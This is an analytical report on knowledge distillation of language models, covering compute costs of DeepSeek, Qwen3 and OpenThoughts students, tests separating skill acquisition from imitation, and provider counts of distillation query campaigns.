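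R1-Zero may still have benefited from other companies' models. DeepSeek says its pre-training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI models, though it says it didn't add them deliberately. To check whether RL works without that help, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1 existed, so its training data couldn't have included o1-style reasoning. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. RL produced reasoning on its own, but DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size, built on a newer base, scored 55.5%.

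DeepSeek also reports that RL brought no meaningful improvement on AIME in its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but began to work at 32 billion parameters and above. The formula suggests one reason, since a weak model gets many groups in which every attempt fails. A teacher is therefore most useful to a developer whose base model is too weak to find good solutions on its own.

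### What the fine-tuning rests on

The cost of fine-tuning looks tiny next to what came before it. Both stages follow the 6ND rule with the same N, so the ratio between them depends only on the number of tokens. Alibaba has reported pre-training the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, this gives:

| Step | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student's base model | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
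| Fine-tuning, one pass | 4.3 billion | 8.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning, two or three passes | 8.6 to 12.9 billion | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Teacher's writing of the examples it kept | 4.3 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |

Pre-training the student took about 4,200 times as much compute as one pass over the examples, and 1,400 to 2,100 times as much as the fine-tuning that DeepSeek actually ran. The teacher, R1, took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to pre-train, slightly less than the student that came close to matching it. Alibaba had paid for the student's pre-training and released the resulting model for free.

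A follower can use an open base model in the same way, as long as someone keeps releasing good ones. A follower that wants a better student than the best open base allows has to pay for the large item in the table.

Epoch AI tried to convert scores like these into compute savings by estimating how much more pre-training an undistilled model would need to match a distilled one. For DeepSeek's students, the estimate is several times as much on GPQA Diamond and hundreds of times or more on MATH. These can't both be the students' general saving, and Epoch AI takes the discrepancy as a sign that single benchmarks are misleading. It also looks at Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

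Epoch AI guesses from this and some weaker evidence about OpenAI's "mini" models that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. It calls the evidence patchy. The guess is still far more useful than the ratio of 4,200, which compares two stages that every student needs.

### On-policy distillation against RL

Alibaba used distillation differently for the smaller Qwen3 models. It owned the teachers, so it could use their output probabilities. It first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on teacher-written text. It then continued training from that checkpoint in two ways, once with RL and once with on-policy distillation, using only math and code problems.

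| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning (RL) on every test and used a tenth of the GPU-hours. Both runs began with the same model, so this is the best-controlled measurement of how much compute a teacher saves in the later stages of training. But the GPU-hours exclude the first stage of training and the compute used to make the teacher. Alibaba also reports only one RL run, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap.

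The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also claims that distillation gave the student abilities that RL didn't. Its evidence is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. RL left this share unchanged, at 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. This is the pattern to expect if RL only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. But each AIME has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem on each exam.

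Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the general result outside Alibaba with its on-policy run, but it used a student and a teacher from the same Qwen3 family, so the run doesn't extend the finding to new models.

Distillation can use small amounts of data. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes training a student on 20,000 solutions written by the teacher, then on 50,000 prompts that the student attempts four times each. Both teacher and student are Alibaba models that had already been through the company's full post-training, so the 20,000 solutions added to a great deal of earlier training.

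A company that buys text through an API can copy the method in the first row of Alibaba's table but not the one in the third, so it can't directly get these savings.

### More examples, better questions and weaker teachers

The most systematic experiments for followers who learn from text alone come from *OpenThoughts*, an open academic project. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the data preparation at a time. In each, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and measured the model's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code and science.

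Scores rose steadily as the best recipes grew from 316 examples to 31,600, with no sign of levelling off. The project's successive public models continue the trend:

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
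| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The last step added only 20% more examples but raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 15 points, because the researchers had also improved the recipe and changed the teacher.

The choice of questions mattered most. With the same teacher and the same number of examples, students trained on the best source of programming questions averaged 17 points higher than those trained on the worst. Drawing on the two best sources gave better results than mixing sixteen. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as using 16 times as many questions. Checking the answers hardly helped, so much of the quality control can apparently be skipped. Students trained on mathematics solutions that GPT had verified averaged 40.0, while those trained on a random selection averaged 41.6.

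Students learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored 8 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on another science test. Students trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics solutions averaged 71.6 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for those trained on R1's. One possible reason is the capacity gap. Another is that QwQ-32B and the student are both Qwen models, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Students trained on programming solutions from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only 0.5 on code.

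These results weaken the idea that a follower needs the frontier model's outputs to do well. But the student had 7 billion parameters, and a follower training a much larger model might gain more from the strongest teacher.

OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 12.4 points over 12 tests. Part of this lead may come from how Guha and colleagues ran the tests. They measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, but DeepSeek reports 49.1%, which would cut the lead on that test from 20.5 points to less than 5. On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which demand specialist knowledge, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%, lower than the 12.4% for DeepSeek's student.

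The project also shows that the cost of the final training run can understate the cost of developing the recipe. One thousand experiments with 31,600 examples each add up to 31.6 million training examples, about 26 times the number in the final dataset. Anyone who copies the published recipe avoids paying for those experiments, as well as for training the teacher.

### What the cheapest copies paid for

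Projects with much smaller budgets have attracted more public attention. In March 2023 a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 short instructions and answers from an OpenAI model. The data cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. Five members of the team compared the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

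Vicuna followed the same month. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so the quoted cost of about $300 covered training but not generating ChatGPT's responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna's answers reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Both evaluations compared chat answers, where a confident, well-organised style can be mistaken for ability.

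The prices also left out the cost of training the base models. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours, while Meta had reported 82,432 hours on the same type of GPU for pre-training LLaMA-7B, about 3,400 times as many. The ratio was much the same for DeepSeek's students two years later.

The copies made in early 2025 were tested on harder problems. Sky-T1, the Berkeley model that cost less than $450, was trained on 17,000 solutions from an earlier version of QwQ-32B. It slightly beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on two mathematics benchmarks but fell far behind it on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The model s1 used only 1,000 examples, with reasoning from Google's Gemini, and took 26 minutes to train on 16 GPUs. It also beat o1-preview in competition mathematics, scoring 57% on AIME 2024, but trailed it in science. LIMO, trained on 817 examples, also scored 57% on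 AIME 2024.

All three started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had pre-trained and fine-tuned, and which could already solve a good share of the easier problems. LIMO argues that pre-training had already supplied the mathematical knowledge, so a few excellent examples were enough to show the model how to use it at length.

A small final dataset can also require a large amount of teacher output. s1 collected Gemini's answers to about 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 examples by difficulty, quality and variety. Training on all 59,000 took over 50 times as many GPU-hours and gave similar scores. The selection therefore saved money only on training the student, which was cheap anyway, because Gemini still had to answer all 59,000 questions.

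These results seem to conflict with the steady gains from more data in OpenThoughts. The student's size and prior training may explain much of the difference. OpenThoughts found that its larger dataset beat both LIMO and s1.1, a version of the s1 data with new solutions, when each was used to train the same 7-billion-parameter student. A thousand examples can bring out reasoning that a strong model nearly has already, but they don't raise it to the level of R1, which scored more than 20 points higher than s1 and LIMO on AIME 2024.

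### Traces, summaries and answers

Nearly all of these students learned from complete reasoning traces. Leading providers now hide or summarise those traces, so it matters how much a student can learn without them.

Alibaba tested Qwen3-8B both when it writes a long trace before answering and when it answers directly, and the comparison gives a first indication.

| Test | With a trace | Without |
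|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 29.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 22.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.0 | 39.3 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 87.4 |
| Following format instructions | 85.0 | 83.0 |

A student that never learned to write long traces would presumably lose the most in competition mathematics and programming, and hardly anything in instruction following. This evidence is indirect, because Alibaba trained the model on traces and then switched them off.

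Boizard and colleagues found in a direct comparison that training on reasoning traces was worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and with larger students. This suggests that hiding the traces does little to hinder a developer distilling a model for simpler tasks. It mainly weakens the student's performance on hard reasoning, where frontier models are furthest ahead.

It isn't clear which parts of a trace a student learns from. If training on verified solutions works no better than training on random ones, as in the OpenThoughts experiments, the student may be learning habits such as checking a step or trying another approach, which a trace can contain even when its answer is wrong. A short summary could omit those parts. None of the experiments above trained a student on a provider's summaries, so the effect on the student's performance is unknown.

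A follower with access only to final answers can also use them as an answer key for RL and let its own model find the reasoning, as R1-Zero did. This doesn't require many problems. Alibaba used 3,995 with checkable answers for the RL stage of its largest Qwen3 model, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. But the model had already been trained on QwQ-32B's traces, and RL requires many attempts at each problem. Hiding traces therefore pushes a follower from SFT towards RL, which took ten times the GPU-hours of on-policy distillation in Alibaba's test.

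### Several teachers and long tasks

By 2026 developers had begun using distillation to combine skills they had already developed separately. They train several specialist models, often by RL, and then teach one student from all of them. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) defines the usual form, in which the subject of each prompt x determines which specialist d(x) acts as the teacher. The student writes a response y, and training reduces

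L = average over x and y of (1/|y|) × Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

Here |y| is the length of the response in tokens, and pₜ and qₜ are the student's and the chosen teacher's distributions over the next token at position t. All the feedback on a programming prompt therefore comes from the programming specialist.

*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, describes doing this with seven specialists, and *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) with four. In both cases, the developers used only the probability that the teacher gave to each token the student had written, not the teacher's whole distribution. The method needs only this one number per token, so it uses little memory and bandwidth. But the developers had to pay to train the specialists first, so the technique saves nothing on RL for a company that doesn't already have its own.

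It also has limits as a way of merging skills. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) notes that on-policy distillation can generalise unevenly across capabilities.

The most commercially important skills are now agentic ones, in which a model uses tools over many steps, for example to find and fix a bug in a large program. DeepSeek's students provide little evidence on whether distillation can teach these skills, because they were trained mostly on single questions and answers. In Alibaba's tests, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 53.5% on calling software functions, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model from the same Qwen2.5 base scored 62.8%. On following instructions over several turns, the student scored 31.3% and Alibaba's model 63.2%. On AIME 2024, by contrast, the student led by 72.6% to 18.8%. Alibaba was comparing a competitor's work with its own, but the pattern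 is what one would expect from the student's training data.

RL for such tasks is also slow. DeepSeek says it did little RL for software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 scored only 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A lab that distills from a model that already has the skill could avoid much of that delay.

*Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) applies on-policy distillation with a separate teacher for each agentic task. For this phase, the student needs some earlier training on the tasks and a working environment to act in. *Motif 3* describes switching off the grading of results during distillation, which removes one cost of RL but not the cost of running the attempts.

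It is much harder to estimate how much data such a student needs than it is for mathematics. If one recorded task runs to 100,000 tokens, a plausible length for a long programming job, then DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens would hold only 43,000 tasks instead of 800,000 examples. Much of each record would be program output that the teacher didn't write. A student might need fewer examples because each contains many decisions, or more because an early error in a long task can spoil everything after it.

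## Laboratory tests that separate transferred skill from imitation

A student can score close to its teacher on AIME, but the score alone doesn't show what the student learned. It may have gained a skill that its base model lacked (acquisition). Training may instead have led it to use a skill that the base model already had (elicitation). Or it may have copied the teacher's style and the answers to familiar questions (imitation).

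The cost implications depend on the explanation. Under elicitation, distillation is cheap because pre-training has already supplied the skill, so a follower can't use a teacher's text to make up for a weak base model. Under acquisition, the follower can, at least in part. Under imitation, the student's benchmark scores overstate what it can do, so a low price for the copy is little evidence that distillation can reproduce the teacher's skill cheaply. Different explanations can fit the same student on different tasks.

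### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Alpaca and Vicuna persuaded many people that a few hundred dollars could produce a model nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea soon afterwards in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned three base models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this output was free because people had already posted it online. The largest part was about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT.

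About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, programming and factual recall, which have definite answers, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's text didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

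The factual test was Natural Questions, a set of short questions about people, places and events on Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | 7-billion-parameter student | 13-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The students had copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers rated this style highly and missed factual errors that take time or expertise to catch.

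The recall scores may partly reflect answer format as well as knowledge. The test counted only exact matches, so a student trained on conversational answers could lose points for stating a correct fact in the wrong form. The 6,000 targeted examples may have helped partly by teaching the student to answer in a few words. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge a tension between conversational training data and such benchmarks, but they don't measure how much of the change in scores it explains.

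"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks by imitation would take a dataset much closer in size to those used in pre-training, and that open developers would gain more by building better base models. It argues that fine-tuning mainly helps a model extract knowledge it already has, a view known as the elicitation hypothesis.

### What reasoning distillation changed

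The 2023 finding that training on a stronger model's text does little for programming and problem solving has not held up. The R1 students' scores contradict it, and so does a smaller experiment with a known starting point. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's reasoning traces. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench. A program checks the answers on both tests, so a confident tone does not raise the score.

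Both the kind of training text and the base model had changed since 2023. On MATH-500, fine-tuning a model on short worked solutions lowered its score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while fine-tuning the same model on long traces raised it to 89.2%. The older finding about the base model holds up well. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of the problems on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics, even with eight attempts at each, and it gained very little from the traces. Li and colleagues found that across eight students, fine-tuning on traces gave about the same improvement as letting the original model try 2 to 16 times and keeping the best answer, which is roughly what we would expect if fine-tuning elicits ability the model already had.

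The warning about human raters also still holds, since the newer work gives no evidence that people have become better at telling a well-written answer from a correct one. So does the finding on factual recall, mostly because reasoning experiments seldom isolate recall. Li and colleagues' student model fell from 74.1% to 73.0% on MMLU after training on R1's traces, but versions trained on traces from a preview of QwQ-32B reached 78% to 80%. A model can reason its way to some MMLU answers, so even those gains don't necessarily mean that the student learned new facts.

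### Does the student solve problems its base model never could?

The most direct test of acquisition against elicitation uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries (Alibaba used k = 64 for its Qwen3 student). If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1% with one attempt (pass@1) and 92% with 256 (pass@256). A base model that almost always fails a problem may therefore have the skill but rarely use it. Training that elicits an existing skill should raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 roughly unchanged, whereas training that teaches a new one should raise both.

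In practice, researchers sample n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the sample are all wrong. The result is then averaged over problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to models trained by RL. The table shows the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 mathematics problems held back from training.

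| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL nearly tripled the score on a single attempt but left the model able to solve fewer problems than before. The pattern recurred in programming and visual reasoning. With six different RL algorithms, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) stayed close to the base model's. On AIME 2024, one RL-trained model could solve 19 problems, all of them among the 23 its base model could solve.

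Unlike the RL-trained models, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns from the teacher, while current RL mostly makes the model more reliable at using the patterns it already has.

Lucky guesses are more likely when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where a program must pass a set of tests and is almost impossible to guess. The checks they describe cover base and RL-trained models but not the distilled student.

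### What the student needs to gain

Distillation doesn't always expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set up training so that the student could learn the teacher's way of reasoning but little else. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter base model attempt each of 7,500 training problems 256 times and dropped every problem it never solved. The teacher, QwQ-32B, then wrote solutions to the remaining problems, and the researchers trained the student on up to four correct solutions per problem.

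This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but as the number of attempts allowed per problem (k) grew, the base model caught up and overtook it. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the student never solved seven. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, failed on only two of them. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student reached 70.0% at pass@256, against 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts. DeepSeek had released its student before that exam was held, so the student can't have memorised the questions.

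Kim and colleagues infer that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two students also differed in their teacher, in the difficulty and subject of the questions, and in the number of examples, which was at least 26 times larger for DeepSeek's student. The gap on AIME 2025 is four problems out of 30. The comparison does show that a modest amount of distillation on problems already within a model's ability behaves much like RL, so a small, cheap student is weak evidence that distillation has transferred anything new.

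Kim and colleagues also complicate the claim that RL only reuses what the base model can do. When they trained a base model on its own correct solutions, its test accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. Training it on the RL version's correct solutions instead raised accuracy by 11.6 points, almost to the RL version's level. The RL version's solutions were evidently better than those the base model usually wrote, even though RL hadn't increased pass@256.

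Later replies are divided. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during RL and found that some went from unsolved to solved within 256 attempts. As training continued, a growing number went from solved to unsolved, which hid the gain in the average. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports expanded reasoning capacity, achieved by choosing and ordering problems according to what the model can already solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues, arguing that ordinary RL can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model's distribution already contains.

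The claim that a model never learns anything new from RL is probably too strong. The claim about distillation is less disputed, but the evidence for it here comes from DeepSeek's small students. It does fit how RL works, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

As a temporary remedy, Yue and colleagues suggest starting RL from a distilled student, which begins with a better set of solutions. They also tested DeepCoder-14B, a programming model made by applying RL to one of DeepSeek's students. RL again improved results when the model had only a few attempts at each problem, but it did not widen the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts.

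### Traces with the wrong answers

Researchers can also test what a student model learns by damaging its training traces and measuring which changes lower its scores. Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from the preview version of QwQ-32B, altered them to make several versions, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. They averaged each model's scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

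| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct traces, all digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Correct traces, reasoning words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Correct traces, steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct traces, steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
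| Correct traces, steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. Shuffling the steps did much more harm than training on wrong answers, which is hard to explain if the student was memorising solutions. However, they describe the loss from wrong-answer traces as only 3.2 points, when correct traces had gained only 9.6, so by that measure wrong answers removed a third of the benefit. The estimate is also rough, since removing 20% of the reasoning words did more harm than removing half of them.

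In a larger follow-up, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss. They had a small Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained separate students on the two sets. The students trained on wrong solutions kept 94.7% of the improvement in mathematics. They even got better at the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied. One student with 4 billion parameters rose from about 13% to 34.6% on those problems, close to the 36.4% that its counterpart trained on correct solutions scored on the training problems.

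Variety in the problems mattered little. Training on many solutions to 500 problems gave about the same results as training on a few solutions to each of 16,000, as long as the total number of solutions was similar. This is in line with the OpenThoughts results. Yu and colleagues then trained larger students only on problems that the students' base models already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and the students still improved on other benchmarks. These results suggest that the training drew out skills the base models already had, rather than teaching them new skills or having them memorise answers.

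The student seems to pick up a habit of persistence. After training on long traces, Li and colleagues' student wrote an average of 15,902 tokens for each AIME problem, 19 times as many as before. *ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models had a lower success rate per attempted solution than their base models, but scored higher overall because they tried more solutions and more varied ones. Part of the skill is therefore extra computation when answering. Whoever runs the model pays for that computation on every question, and the cost doesn't appear in the developer's training bill.

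*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial school mathematics, where a program can check every step. A model trained on traces from other problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, though each trace it wrote had nothing to do with the question. But models trained on clean traces did far better on problems that needed more steps than those in training, a difference that familiar test questions can hide.

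*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) argues that the abandoned attempts in a teacher's reasoning trace can mislead a small student model, which may learn more from shorter chains. According to *Beyond the Answer* (2026), earlier controlled work found that traces written to justify an answer given in advance can make distillation worse, even when the answer is right. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes using this sensitivity as a defence: a provider would rewrite its traces so that each conclusion comes before the working. People can still follow the rewritten traces, but they are hard for student models to learn from.

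*ReNIO* (2026) found that students in on-policy distillation learned more from the teacher's feedback on their incorrect attempts than on their correct ones. The student made these mistakes and the teacher corrected them, so the result doesn't show that a student can learn from a teacher's mistakes.

### New exams, altered questions and untaught fields

A student model that has only learned the answers to public benchmarks should do poorly on a new exam. DeepSeek's smallest student passed this test on AIME 2025, at least in the sense that it beat its base model. Yu and colleagues repeated their comparison on AIME 2026 and a recent version of LiveCodeBench, and traces with wrong answers again worked almost as well as correct ones. The Qwen3 models date from 2025, so they can't have been trained on the 2026 exam.

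A lower score on a new exam is harder to interpret, because the exam may be more difficult. OpenThinker2-7B scored 22 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter student, before any RL, scored 12 points lower. The extra 10-point drop could mean that OpenThinker2 was overfitted to the older problems, but it amounts to only three questions.

Altering the questions avoids the problem of unequal exams. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, GPT-5 changes the names and numbers in a school mathematics problem but keeps the steps needed to solve it. A student that remembers the original answer will get the new version wrong. Reversing a problem is a stricter test. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models often fail on the inverse of a problem they can solve forwards, and gives the example of a model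 that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 but not 3 + 2 = 5.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled students memorised less of their training text than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and generalised better. Memorisation here means reproducing text word for word, though, and a student can learn a narrow trick without doing that.

Yu and colleagues' gains in untaught fields are less impressive than they first appear. Training only on mathematics solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B from 5.6% to 29.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Competition mathematics does not teach programming, so the model must already have had programming ability that its base score did not reflect. Some base scores in the same experiments were also suspiciously low. Two of the models scored 14% and 16% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four options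 would give 25%. They were probably failing to state an answer in the required form, and any training that fixed this would have looked like a gain in science.

Distillation can make some skills worse. Li and colleagues' original model scored 42.3% on school mathematics in several languages, while their six distilled versions scored between 30% and 39%. The QwQ preview was the teacher for four of the six and scored only 19.1%, so those four may have picked up its weakness along with its strengths.

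Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested R1, its six students and ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models on reasoning tasks borrowed from psychology. They wanted to see whether models generate the most tokens on the problems that take people longest. The correlation between token count and human response time was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the students. Hu and colleagues see this as superficial mimicry, because the students had learned to write at length but not when doing so was worthwhile.

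The students did better on accuracy in the same experiment, averaging 96.4% on syllogisms against 83.9% for the ordinary models, and 87.2% against 78.7% on problems about relations between objects. The gap was smaller on common-sense judgements about causes, at 67.1% against 64.8%, and the 32-billion-parameter student did worse than its counterpart. A student can spread its effort badly and still solve more problems, so these results show poor use of a skill more than the lack of one. They also suggest that R1's traces help more with formal logic than with common sense.

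Training on a single task may hardly transfer to other tasks. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes student models that were distilled on one puzzle, in which a model must discover a hidden rule by testing guesses, and then tested on another puzzle that calls for the same kind of exploration. The base model succeeded on 32% of the second puzzles, and the distilled versions on 34% and 36%. A better prompt raised the base model to 40% without any training.

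Distillation can improve a student model's answers while making its reasoning worse. In a medical experiment, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation improved accuracy, but the error rate in steps that proposed or compared diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. A doctor would be worse off relying on the student's explanation than looking only at its answer.

### What each test can establish

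The table lists what each hypothesis predicts for a student model whose benchmark scores have risen. The predictions are inferences from the experiments described so far, and some have had little testing, especially for long tasks.

| Test | Acquisition: the student gained a skill | Elicitation: training brought out an existing skill | Imitation: the student copied manner and familiar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
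| Fresh questions | The gain holds up | The gain holds up | The gain mostly disappears |
| Altered questions | The gain holds up if the skill is general | The gain holds up where the base model sometimes succeeds | The student repeats old answers or methods |
| Untaught fields | Gains only where the new skill applies | Gains wherever the base model had unused knowledge | The manner carries over and accuracy doesn't |
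| Pass@k at large k | Above the base model | About the same as the base model | No better than the base model |
| Factual recall | More facts, in subjects the training covered | The same facts, stated more reliably | The same facts or fewer, stated more confidently |
| Long tasks | Completes tasks the base model never completes | Completes more of those it sometimes completes | Plausible steps but few completed tasks |
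| Further RL | Ends above the base model given the same RL | The base model given the same RL catches up | Little gain, because few attempts succeed |

Fresh questions can rule out memorised answers, but they can't show whether a student gained a skill or already had it. Pass@k can separate those two cases, but it reveals little about the style of the answers, and the result depends on k, the number of attempts. Kim and colleagues note that 256 failed attempts show only that the chance of success is probably below 1.2%. If training raises that chance from one in a thousand to one in two, it has technically brought out an existing skill, but the skill is new in practice to anyone who has no way to check a thousand answers.

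A failed test is just as ambiguous. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student did badly at following instructions over several turns, perhaps only because it had trained mostly on single questions. The type of training data also matters when a student learns from answers without traces. *Avoid Overstretching LLMs for every Enterprise Task* (2026) predicts that a student trained only on final answers can match its teacher on typical inputs but fail on longer or recombined ones. The choice of test inputs would then determine whether the student appeared to have acquired the skill or only imitated its teacher.

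The comparison also needs access to a clean base model, which may not be available for a follower's commercial product. The company may keep its base model private, or the model may already have learned from another company's outputs during pre-training, as DeepSeek's did from web pages. If it has, a high pass@k for the base model would make distillation look like elicitation, even though some of the skill came from a teacher during pre-training.

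## Recorded query campaigns: exchanges, tokens and dollars

When a commercial developer distils a competitor's model, usually only the developer knows how much of that model's output it trained on. The best outside evidence comes from providers, who can count the requests that reach their models and try to work out who sent them. They report these counts in exchanges, each a request and its reply. To compare an exchange count with a training set, we have to convert it to tokens, and to compare it with a budget, we have to convert those tokens to dollars.

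### What the providers have counted

The first detailed counts came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to an Anthropic official in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The same month, Google reported an attack on its Gemini models involving 100,000 queries, according to the security and law site Lawfare.

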